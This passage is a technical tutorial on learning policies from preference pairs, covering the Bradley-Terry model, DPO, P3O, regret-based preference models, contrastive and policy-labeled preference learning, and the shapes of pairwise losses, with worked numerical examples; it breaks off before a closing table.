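# Learning policies from ranked preference pairs with pairwise losses

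## Preferences, policies and the terms used

Preference-based learning trains a system from judgments that one of its outputs is better than another. For example, a person watches a robot try twice to pour a glass of water, or reads two summaries of the same article, and picks the better one without grading either. The training procedure turns each judgment into a penalty and adjusts the system to lower the total penalty. Engineers have used the approach on simulated robots, video games and language models.

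The older alternative is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone has to specify that reward, and the result is often poor. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera registers no dirt, and so may learn to cover the dirt up. In its cancer treatment example, the designer wants to avoid the patient's death above all else, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms. The designer therefore has to pick an arbitrary finite number, which a doctor who only compares two courses of treatment does not have to do.

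### Policies and outputs

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action or output in a situation. For example, a driving policy might brake with probability 0.9 at an amber light. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, such as the successive joint angles and motor commands of a robot arm lifting a cup. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and the policy gives a probability to every possible response. "Output" here means whatever the judge compares, either a trajectory or a response.

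A language model's response and a robot's trajectory are both sequences of actions. A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A robot's environment usually adds some randomness, for example when a wheel slips or a ball bounces oddly. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow them.

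### Judgments, ties and orders

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same situation and a judgment of which is better, for example two summaries of one article with the first marked as the winner. The notation A ≻ B means that A is better than B. A tie, written A ~ B, means that neither is better, as when two translations differ only by a comma. A judge may also be unable to compare two outputs, which is different from finding them equal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let human raters give any of these answers, kept the ties as training data and discarded the pairs that raters could not compare.

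A set of judgments may or may not form a ranking. A strict order is a relation that is asymmetric (if A ≻ B, then B ≻ A is false) and transitive (if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C). The finishing order of a race without ties is a strict order, and it is also total because it ranks every pair of runners. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Wirth and colleagues attribute such gaps to judging on several criteria at once. For example, one robot path may be faster and another safer, with no rule for deciding whether speed or safety matters more.

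An equivalence relation is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if x is related to y, then y is related to x) and transitive. "Has the same number of words as" is an equivalence relation among responses. An equivalence relation sorts outputs into groups called equivalence classes, and every output belongs to exactly one. If tying is an equivalence relation, each class is a set of outputs that all tie with one another, such as all the essays in a pile that received a B.

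Real ties are often not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) counts reflexivity and symmetry as part of what indifference means, but treats transitivity as controversial and gives a well-known counterexample. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so every adjacent pair is a tie, but the first and last cups are plainly different.

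Ties can fail to be transitive with only three outputs. A proof in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) uses three outputs with true rewards of 1, 1/3 and 0, where the true reward is a number for how good an output is, hidden from the learner. If the outputs are labelled A, B and C from best to worst, a judge who detects every difference ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C. A judge who cannot detect differences smaller than 0.7 reports A ~ B and B ~ C, because those gaps are 2/3 and 1/3, but A ≻ C, because that gap is 1. No division into equivalence classes fits all three reports, since the two ties would put A and C in the same class.

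### The Bradley-Terry model

Judges also make mistakes and disagree with one another, so most of the theory treats a judgment as a random event whose probability depends on the true rewards. The link function converts the difference between two outputs' true rewards into the probability that one is preferred to the other. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, Zhang and Ying (2025) assume only that this function increases with the difference, equals 1/2 when the difference is zero, and gives the two outputs in a pair probabilities that add up to 1.

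The usual choice is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). It yields the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward of A. For the three outputs above, the model gives these probabilities:

- A beats B with probability σ(2/3) = 0.661
- A beats C with probability σ(1) = 0.731
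- B beats C with probability σ(1/3) = 0.583

The worst output still beats the best one about 27% of the time. A learner trained on a single comparison between A and C therefore has a fair chance of being misled, and needs repeated or overlapping comparisons to recover the order.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes none of the three probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win and the ratings have no other meaning.

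The model makes the fairly strong assumption that people's chance of a mistaken judgment shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues did not think this was true of human raters, and assumed instead that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however large the gap. With that correction, the probability that A beats C drops from 0.731 to about 0.708. The model also doesn't allow ties. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, one of the two outputs always wins, even when their rewards are equal, although extensions from 1967 and 1970 set aside some probability for ties.

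### What training tries to maximise

Given a reward, one might simply look for the policy with the highest expected reward. In the example, that policy always produces A. When the reward is itself an estimate from comparisons, this is risky, so it is common to add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training began. The goal is then to find the policy π that maximises

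E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an output drawn from π, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of outputs on which the estimated reward is accurate, and it preserves variety, where training might otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

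The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each output of the trained policy has a probability ratio, which is its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy seldom produces.

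The best policy for this goal has a simple form. It multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z the sum of the numerators over all outputs. Suppose that the reference policy is uniform, as Shi and colleagues assume, and take β = 0.5. The three factors are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(2/3) = 1.95 and exp(0) = 1. Since the reference probabilities are all equal they cancel, and dividing each factor by the total of 10.34 gives the optimal policy. The table also shows how it changes with β.

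| Output | True reward | Reference policy | Optimal, β = 0.5 | Optimal, β = 0.1 | Optimal, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.715 | 0.999 | 0.371 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.188 | 0.001 | 0.325 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.304 |

The optimal policy almost always produces A when β is small, while a large β keeps it close to the reference policy. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.778 and a divergence of 0.318, for a total of 0.778 − 0.5 × 0.318 = 0.619. Always producing A gives a reward of 1 but a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, so the total is only 0.451, barely above the reference policy's 0.444. The optimal policy at this β still produces the worst output about one time in ten.

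These probabilities differ from the judge's. The judge prefers A to C 73% of the time, but when the optimal policy produces one of the two, it produces A 88% of the time. The two figures would be equal if β were 1. How strongly a given difference in reward affects the policy depends on β, not on the judge's consistency.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The learner never observes the true rewards, only the comparisons. Zhang and Ying divide the methods for learning a policy from these comparisons into reward inference and direct policy optimisation.

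Reward inference has two stages. The first trains a reward model, typically a neural network, to score outputs so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the scores match the recorded judgments as closely as possible. The second runs ordinary reinforcement learning with those scores in place of a hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues ran the two stages at the same time, repeatedly refitting the reward model to the growing set of judgments as raters compared short clips from the trajectories the policy was generating.

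Using a reward model reduces the human feedback needed, because the model can score outputs that no person has looked at. Christiano and colleagues' raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. But the model can overrate outputs that no person has checked, and reinforcement learning will find some of these because it searches for high scores. Zhang and Ying add that reward models overfit and are hard to evaluate without a true reward to compare them against.

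Direct policy optimisation trains the policy itself with the pairwise loss, a penalty that depends on the scores of both outputs in a pair, without a separate reward model. The best-known example is Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO rewrites the reward in terms of the policy that maximises it and computes each output's score from its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Training then resembles ordinary classification and does not require the model to generate new text.

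The same idea applies to trajectories. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores a trajectory by multiplying together the policy's probabilities for its actions and raising the product to a power α. The modelled probability that one trajectory beats another is the first trajectory's score divided by the sum of both scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with α times the log-probability of the trajectory's actions in place of the reward.

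DPO itself transfers less easily to robots. Its algebra relies on the closed-form optimal policy given above, which assumes that the policy can shift probability freely from one output to another. A language model can do this because it chooses every token. A robot chooses its actions but cannot control whether a wheel slips, so it may be unable to make a good trajectory more likely without also making some bad ones more likely. Zhang and Ying therefore restrict DPO's derivation to one-step choices and to environments without randomness. They also point out that DPO, like reward inference, assumes the link function is known in advance. If people's judgments do not follow the logistic curve, both methods fit the wrong model.

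### From robots to language models

Work on combining preference learning with reinforcement learning began in earnest in the early 2010s, when Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented the method in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* as a first step towards integrating the two fields. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with swarm robotics in mind, because an expert can recognise good collective behaviour but can hardly write a reward for each robot. Their expert compared each new demonstration with the best one so far, and about two dozen such rankings produced a competent policy on two small simulated problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues inferred rewards with deep neural networks, then used them to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots, with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times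 as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort, because their raters watched clips of one to two seconds rather than whole trajectories. Researchers then applied the same two-stage procedure to language models, and it became the standard way of fitting them to human preferences. DPO followed in 2023 as a simpler substitute. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, which used models of no more than 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than the usual reinforcement-learning method and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

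## From a comparison to a margin between two outputs

A pairwise loss depends on the margin between two outputs, which is the better output's score minus the worse one's. In DPO, the score comes from the formula for the optimal policy, and a similar construction works for robot trajectories.

### Turning a policy into a score

With x for the prompt and y for a response, the optimal policy from the previous section is

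π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For a language model, nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token responses.

Rafailov and colleagues run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

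The score is the term with the probability ratio. In the running example, β is 0.5, the reference policy is uniform and Z is 10.34/3 = 3.45, so β log Z is 0.619. Adding this to each score recovers the true rewards:

| Output | Optimal probability | Ratio to reference | Score | Score + 0.619 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.715 | 2.14 | 0.381 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.188 | 0.57 | −0.285 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.097 | 0.29 | −0.619 | 0.000 |

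Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x). This intractable sum cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses, so it no longer needs to be computed. The margin between A and C is 0.381 − (−0.619) = 1, which equals the gap between their true rewards.

During training, the optimal policy is unknown. DPO therefore computes the scores from the current policy π and treats them as if they were rewards. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the margin is

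d = β · log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))

and the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded judgment is σ(d). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(d)

The loss equals 0.693 when the margin d is 0, 0.313 when d is 1, and 1.313 when d is −1. Other decreasing functions of d can replace it, and the next section compares them.

In practice, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt, people pick the better one, and training lowers the average loss over the recorded pairs. The loss for each pair requires only four log-probabilities, one for each response under the trained policy and under the reference policy. When the pairs come from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the winning responses, so that it starts close to the data.

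### One gradient step

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters:

∇L = −β · σ(−d) · (∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x))

A step against this gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(−d) is the pair's weight, which equals the probability of the opposite judgment under the current scores. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of only 0.047, while a wrongly ordered pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.881. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

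Suppose that the policy in the running example has one adjustable number for each output, and that an output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. All three numbers start at 0, so the policy matches the uniform reference. A judge then prefers A to C. The margin is 0, the weight is 0.5, and the gradient is −0.25 for A's number, 0 for B's and 0.25 for C's. A step of size 1 has these effects:

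| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.333 | 0.419 |
| Probability of B | 0.333 | 0.327 |
| Probability of C | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| Margin of A over C | 0 | 0.25 |
| Loss on the pair | 0.693 | 0.576 |
| Weight of the pair | 0.5 | 0.438 |

B's probability falls slightly, although nobody compared it with anything, because the three probabilities must add up to 1.

If the next judge prefers C to A, the margin for that judgment is −0.25 and its weight is 0.562. The policy therefore moves back by more than a second vote for A would have moved it forward. With many judges, the updates in the two directions cancel when the margin is 1, because the 73.1% of judgments that favour A each have a weight of 0.269 and the 26.9% that favour C each have a weight of 0.731. The policy is then e² = 7.39 times as likely to produce A as C, the same ratio as in the optimal policy. But B's probability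 could still be anything, because no judge has compared B with A or C.

### Rewards that differ by a prompt-only term

The cancellation of Z(x) reflects a general limit on what comparisons can reveal. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

For example, one reward might score every summary of an article 5 points higher than the other reward, and every answer to a chemistry question 3 points lower. The shift is constant within each prompt, so it leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. The two rewards also have the same optimal policy, since f(x) multiplies every numerator by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

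This is an equivalence relation, so it sorts rewards into classes. Under mild assumptions, each class contains a reward that DPO can express as a score. In the running example, that reward has the values 0.381, −0.285 and −0.619. DPO loses nothing by considering only such rewards, because all rewards in a class lead to the same policy.

Comparing rewards across prompts is meaningless for the same reason. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that the choice of f(x) can make a response to one prompt score above or below a response to another without changing the fit to any recorded judgment.

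This arbitrary term can nevertheless affect a reward-based method. Wu and colleagues prove that it affects proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models at the time. PPO subtracts an estimate of the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, then makes the response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. A separate network learns this estimate, called the value.

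Suppose the value estimate starts at 0 and the policy produces B, whose reward is 1/3. PPO then makes B more likely. If the reward model had given every response to this prompt 1 point less, B's reward would be −2/3 and PPO would make B less likely, even though both reward models fit the human judgments equally well.

The shift does limited harm because it doesn't change the policy gradient averaged over all possible responses, and the value network can learn it over time. But a training batch contains only a few responses per prompt, so the shift adds noise, especially early in training. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers PPO with a learned value function that starts from the same point for both rewards. Subtracting the average reward of several responses to the same prompt would cancel the shift.

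Their own method, pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O), removes the value network. The ordinary policy gradient is the sum of r(y)∇π(y) over all responses. Subtracting the policy's average reward from each r(y) leaves this sum unchanged. Wu and colleagues write that average as a sum over a second response, which turns the gradient into an average over pairs of responses y₁ and y₂ drawn from the policy:

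½ · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · ∇ log(π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x))

Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the reward difference. P3O's gradient has the same direction as DPO's, but its weight is half the measured reward gap. For A and C the weight is 0.5, against DPO's βσ(0) = 0.25 at the start of training. P3O also limits how far the policy can move in one update, and it still needs a reward model and newly generated responses.

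Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, with models of 1 and 6 billion parameters. In dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge, P3O won 57.0% of comparisons with PPO and 69.3% with the model before preference training. They also ran an online version of DPO, in which the reward model labelled new pairs. It won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when the reward model was the judge but 45.4% when GPT-4 was, and it had moved further from the reference policy. These results fit the theory, but P3O also differs from PPO in other ways, such as updating whole responses rather than single tokens, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the prompt-only term.

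### Scoring trajectories by return or by regret

Robot trajectories can be long, so raters often compare short segments instead. Two segments may start in different situations and stop before the task ends, so it is less clear what a rater is judging. Most work assumes that raters judge segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this assumption with an example. An agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will choose between them at random, but most people would prefer the one that moves towards the goal.

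Knox and colleagues propose scoring a segment by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. Let V*(s) be the total future reward that an optimal policy expects from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected total if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. Then

regret = sum over the segment of V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)

An optimal action adds zero to a segment's regret, and a worse action adds a positive amount. The probability of preferring segment A to segment B is σ(regret of B − regret of A).

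In a deterministic environment, the intermediate values cancel, and regret is V* at the start of the segment minus the sum of its partial return and V* at the end. Suppose two segments each have a partial return of −2 and start five steps from the goal, where V* is −5. The good segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The bad one ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) also gives a regret of 4 for this example. The regret model predicts that raters will choose the good segment with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.98.

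The return and regret models agree when the segments share a starting state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the value of the starting state then cancels, just as a prompt-only term does. The choice between them therefore matters mainly for segments of longer tasks.

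Regret also depends on the quality of a decision rather than on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even when the ticket wins. The partial-return model would score a winning ticket above a losing one, but the regret model would score them equally because Q* averages over the possible outcomes.

This difference affects what a learner can recover even from unlimited data. Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that yields either a prize or −10 with equal probability. A judge who always prefers the higher return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. In the grid task, adding 2 points to every step changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. Equal-length segments still compare the same way, but the best policy now avoids the goal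 forever. Knox and colleagues prove that judgments based on regret always contain enough information to recover the optimal policies.

Knox and colleagues also tested both models on human judgments. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards and costs expressed in dollars, and then compared pairs of short segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgments from 50 people. The regret model predicted these judgments better, with an average logistic loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This modest difference is roughly equivalent to giving the recorded judgment a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.54. With large training sets, both models led to nearly optimal policies, and with small ones the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected part of the data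 solely to help the partial-return model. Without those data, it did worse than a random policy.

The main objection to the regret model is that it requires the rater to know what optimal behaviour looks like. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between return and regret in which the rater only needs to understand how the environment responds to the policy under evaluation.

### Contrastive preference learning

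Computing regret seems to require V* and Q*, which are hard to learn. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this with the same inversion that produces DPO. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus of −α log π(a|s) to the reward at each step to encourage variety. The optimal policy then satisfies

π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / α)

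This has the same form as the optimal policy for language models, with Q* in place of the reward and V* in place of β log Z. Taking logarithms gives

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = α · log π*(a|s)

The left-hand side is the negative of one step's regret. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) therefore replaces it with the log-probability of the action under the policy in training. A segment's score is

score = sum over the segment of γ^t · α · log π(a_t|s_t)

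where the discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The loss is again −log σ(d), and training needs no reward model or value network.

For example, suppose the policy gives the two actions in the winning segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the losing segment 0.1 and 0.2. The products are 0.2 and 0.02. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, the margin is 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, and the modelled probability of the recorded judgment is 0.76.

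This score does not include the environment's transition probabilities, so CPL can handle random outcomes, such as a wheel slipping, which DPO's derivation could not. But CPL assumes that raters judge each action by its average consequences. DPO is the special case of CPL in which each segment is a single action from a shared starting state and the score divides the action's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy.

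Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited judgments that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies have the same loss. Suppose there are three possible actions and judges have compared only the first two, preferring each equally often. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) has the same loss as one with probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The second policy usually takes the third action, which appears nowhere in the data and could be dangerous on a robot.

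They fix this by multiplying the losing segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising both segments' log-probabilities by the same amount then lowers the loss, so the loss favours policies that stay close to the data. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss on one comparison is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second. They adapted this fix from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which scores a policy by its distance from each segment and has the same problem, since adding an equal amount to both distances changes nothing.

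Hejna and colleagues' main experiments used six simulated tasks from the robotics benchmark MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. For each task, they trained a policy to about 50% success, recorded 2,500 attempts and cut out segments of 64 steps. They used regret estimates from a second, fully successful policy to decide which segment in each pair was better. The dense datasets included every pair among 2,500 segments, while the sparse ones contained 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 segments.

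With the robot's state as input, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks using sparse comparisons, and did even better with dense ones. It was also compared on camera images with P-IQL, which learns a reward model and then a policy from the recorded data. CPL won on four tasks and tied on another with dense comparisons, and the two methods were about equal with sparse ones. CPL also had fewer parameters than P-IQL (2.1 million against 9.6 million) and trained faster (10.2 hours against 16.5).

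Because the labels came from estimated regret, these experiments tested CPL on judgments that fit its assumption. Its results on human judgments were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 human comparisons for each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, and trained a separate model to label more pairs. CPL scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, against 88.6 for P-IQL, but only 48.3 on one walking dataset, against 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking judgments may not follow the regret model, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance.

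### Segments from other policies

CPL's score assumes that the agent will act optimally after each action in the segment, but most recorded segments come from policies that would not. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch can mislead the learner. In their example, a poor policy does better from one state and the optimal policy does better from another. If the data don't record which policy produced which segment, the judgments seem to contradict each other, and the learner treats the conflict as randomness in the environment.

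Cho and colleagues therefore define regret as V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a and then continues with the policy π that produced the segment. They prove that Q* exceeds Q^π by α times D, the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences between π and the optimal policy over the states that π visits afterwards. The negative regret of one step is then

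α · (log π*(a|s) − D)

The first term is CPL's score, and D corrects for how badly the segment's policy would have continued. As in CPL, the policy being trained replaces π* in the loss. Training then makes the winning actions more likely and also moves the policy towards the one that produced the winner and away from the one that produced the loser. Estimating D exactly would require many extra simulations, so policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) uses the next few steps of the recorded segment instead. With zero lookahead steps, PPL becomes CPL.

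They tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks, with one set of data from policies with about 50% success and another that mixed policies with 20% and 50% success. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates in percent were:

| Data | Imitating the winners | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success level, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One success level, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
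| Mixed, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and had the best result of the four methods in 14. On average, CPL did worse than imitating the winning segments, which conflicts with Hejna and colleagues' results, possibly because Cho and colleagues generated their labels by a simpler procedure that they acknowledge may be noisier. The comparison is stronger evidence for the correction than for how good CPL is.

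The correction also depends on knowing which policy produced each segment. When Cho and colleagues withheld this information and assumed that each segment came from a policy certain to take the recorded actions, performance dropped only slightly on the data from a single success level but substantially on the mixed data, where the correction matters most. They also did not use human raters. A person watching a short clip cannot see how the policy would have continued, so it remains unclear whether human judgments follow this definition of regret.

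The missing information is less of a problem when the learner generates its own segments during training, because each segment then comes from a known policy. In this setting, PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE on five tasks with 8.8% as many parameters. PPL started from scratch, whereas PEBBLE, a reward-model method, begins with a period of unsupervised practice.

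## The shape of the loss

The margin d measures how strongly the policy, relative to its reference, favours the winner of a pair over the loser. DPO turns the margin into a loss with the logistic function, but many other functions also reward the policy for putting the winner ahead. They differ in the size of their gradient on pairs that the policy gets wrong, and in whether the gradient falls to zero on pairs that it gets right.

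### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

The three best-known choices are:

- logistic (DPO): log(1 + exp(−d)), with slope −σ(−d)
- hinge (SLiC): max(0, 1 − d), with slope −1 below d = 1 and 0 above it
- squared (IPO): (d − 1)², with slope 2(d − 1)

Where the slope is negative, training raises the margin, and where it is positive, training lowers it.

| Margin | Logistic loss | Slope | Hinge loss | Slope | Squared loss | Slope |
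|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | −0.881 | 3 | −1 | 9 | −6 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.127 | −0.119 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The logistic, hinge and squared losses all push a margin of −2 upwards. At a margin of 5, the logistic loss still pushes up very weakly, the hinge loss has no effect, and the squared loss pushes down. The squared loss even penalises a margin of 5 more than a margin of −2, although the policy orders the pair correctly at 5 and incorrectly at −2.

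Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) applied the hinge loss to language models, ranking outputs by their similarity to a reference text from the dataset. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept the loss but ranked outputs by human preference. Their margin is the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, with no reference policy, and the loss reaches zero when this difference is 1. To keep the model near its starting point, they add a term that rewards it for giving high probability to a good target text. In a human evaluation on 100 Reddit posts, raters chose the resulting summaries as the best of four 73% of the time. A 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model won 66% of comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter model trained by PPO. However, its summaries were slightly longer and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model had labelled its training pairs, so the comparison does not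 isolate the effect of the hinge loss.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced the squared loss as identity preference optimisation (IPO). The loss is derived from an objective that needs no reward, which is to maximise the probability that the policy's output beats an output from the dataset, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO's objective has the same form, but with the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), in place of the probability p. Under log-odds, raising a win probability from 0.98 to 0.99 is worth about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67, whereas IPO values the second change 17 times as much.

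To turn this goal into a pairwise loss, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use each judgment twice. With h for the difference between the two log-probability ratios, the judgment has a target of 1/τ in the order winner–loser and 0 in the reverse order. Adding the two squared errors gives, up to constants,

(h − 1/(2τ))²

This matches (d − 1)² when β = 2τ, since d = βh.

### Which functions are valid

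Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put these methods into one family. They treat predicting which of two outputs a judge will prefer as binary classification, for which statisticians have studied many losses. Any such loss f can train a reward model through f(r(w) − r(l)), or train the policy directly if d replaces the reward difference. They prove that the policy that minimises the pairwise loss is also the best KL-penalised policy for the reward that minimises f.

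They require f to be convex, which means that its slope never decreases, and to slope downwards at a margin of zero. If f is also continuously differentiable, a classical result called Bayes consistency guarantees that the best margin has the right sign. To see why, suppose judges prefer A to B with probability p. The expected loss is

p · f(d) + (1 − p) · f(−d)

and its slope at d = 0 is (2p − 1) · f′(0). When p is above 1/2 this is negative, so the loss falls as the margin moves towards A, and convexity rules out a lower point on the other side. The function d² fails the test because its slope at zero is 0, so it would keep the policy at the reference whatever the judges preferred.

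Valid losses agree on the sign of the margin but not on its size. If A and B are the only outputs, the expected loss is lowest at these margins:

| Probability that A wins | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.731 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

The logistic loss recovers the log-odds of p, the probability that one item is preferred to the other. These log-odds equal the reward gap if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The squared loss recovers 2p − 1, which also determines p. The hinge loss keeps only the direction of the preference, so a bare majority counts as much as unanimity.

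These guarantees assume that each pair's margin can be set independently of the others. In practice, margins are differences between scores, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C, and these three margins cannot all be 1. Tang and colleagues conjecture that some of the results still hold when the Bradley-Terry model is approximately correct, but leave the proof to future work.

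Their framework also yields new methods, including the exponential loss exp(−d), the truncated quadratic max(0, 1 − d)² and the Savage loss 1/(1 + exp(d))². They list the Savage loss as convex, but it levels off at 1 for very negative margins, which no convex decreasing function can do. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *DPO Unchained* that the loss doesn't have to be convex. They build on proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. They prove that any valid combination of reward formula and loss in their framework is compatible with any of its models of human choice, some of which let the judge abstain. A designer therefore doesn't have to adopt the Bradley-Terry model to justify the loss.

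### When A always beats B

Suppose that A and B are the only outputs, the reference policy is uniform and every judge prefers A. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin d grows, so DPO drives the probability of A to 1 for every β, even a very large one that should hold the policy near the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "unbounded preference pushing". The hinge and squared losses reach their minimum at d = 1, where the probability of A is σ(1/β). This is 0.88 for β = 0.5 and 0.55 for β = 5, so β still controls how far the policy moves.

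With three outputs and one judgment for each pair, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C, the squared loss cannot bring every margin to 1. It settles on margins of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. The hinge loss reaches zero with margins of 1, 1 and 2. The policies at which training from the uniform reference ends are:

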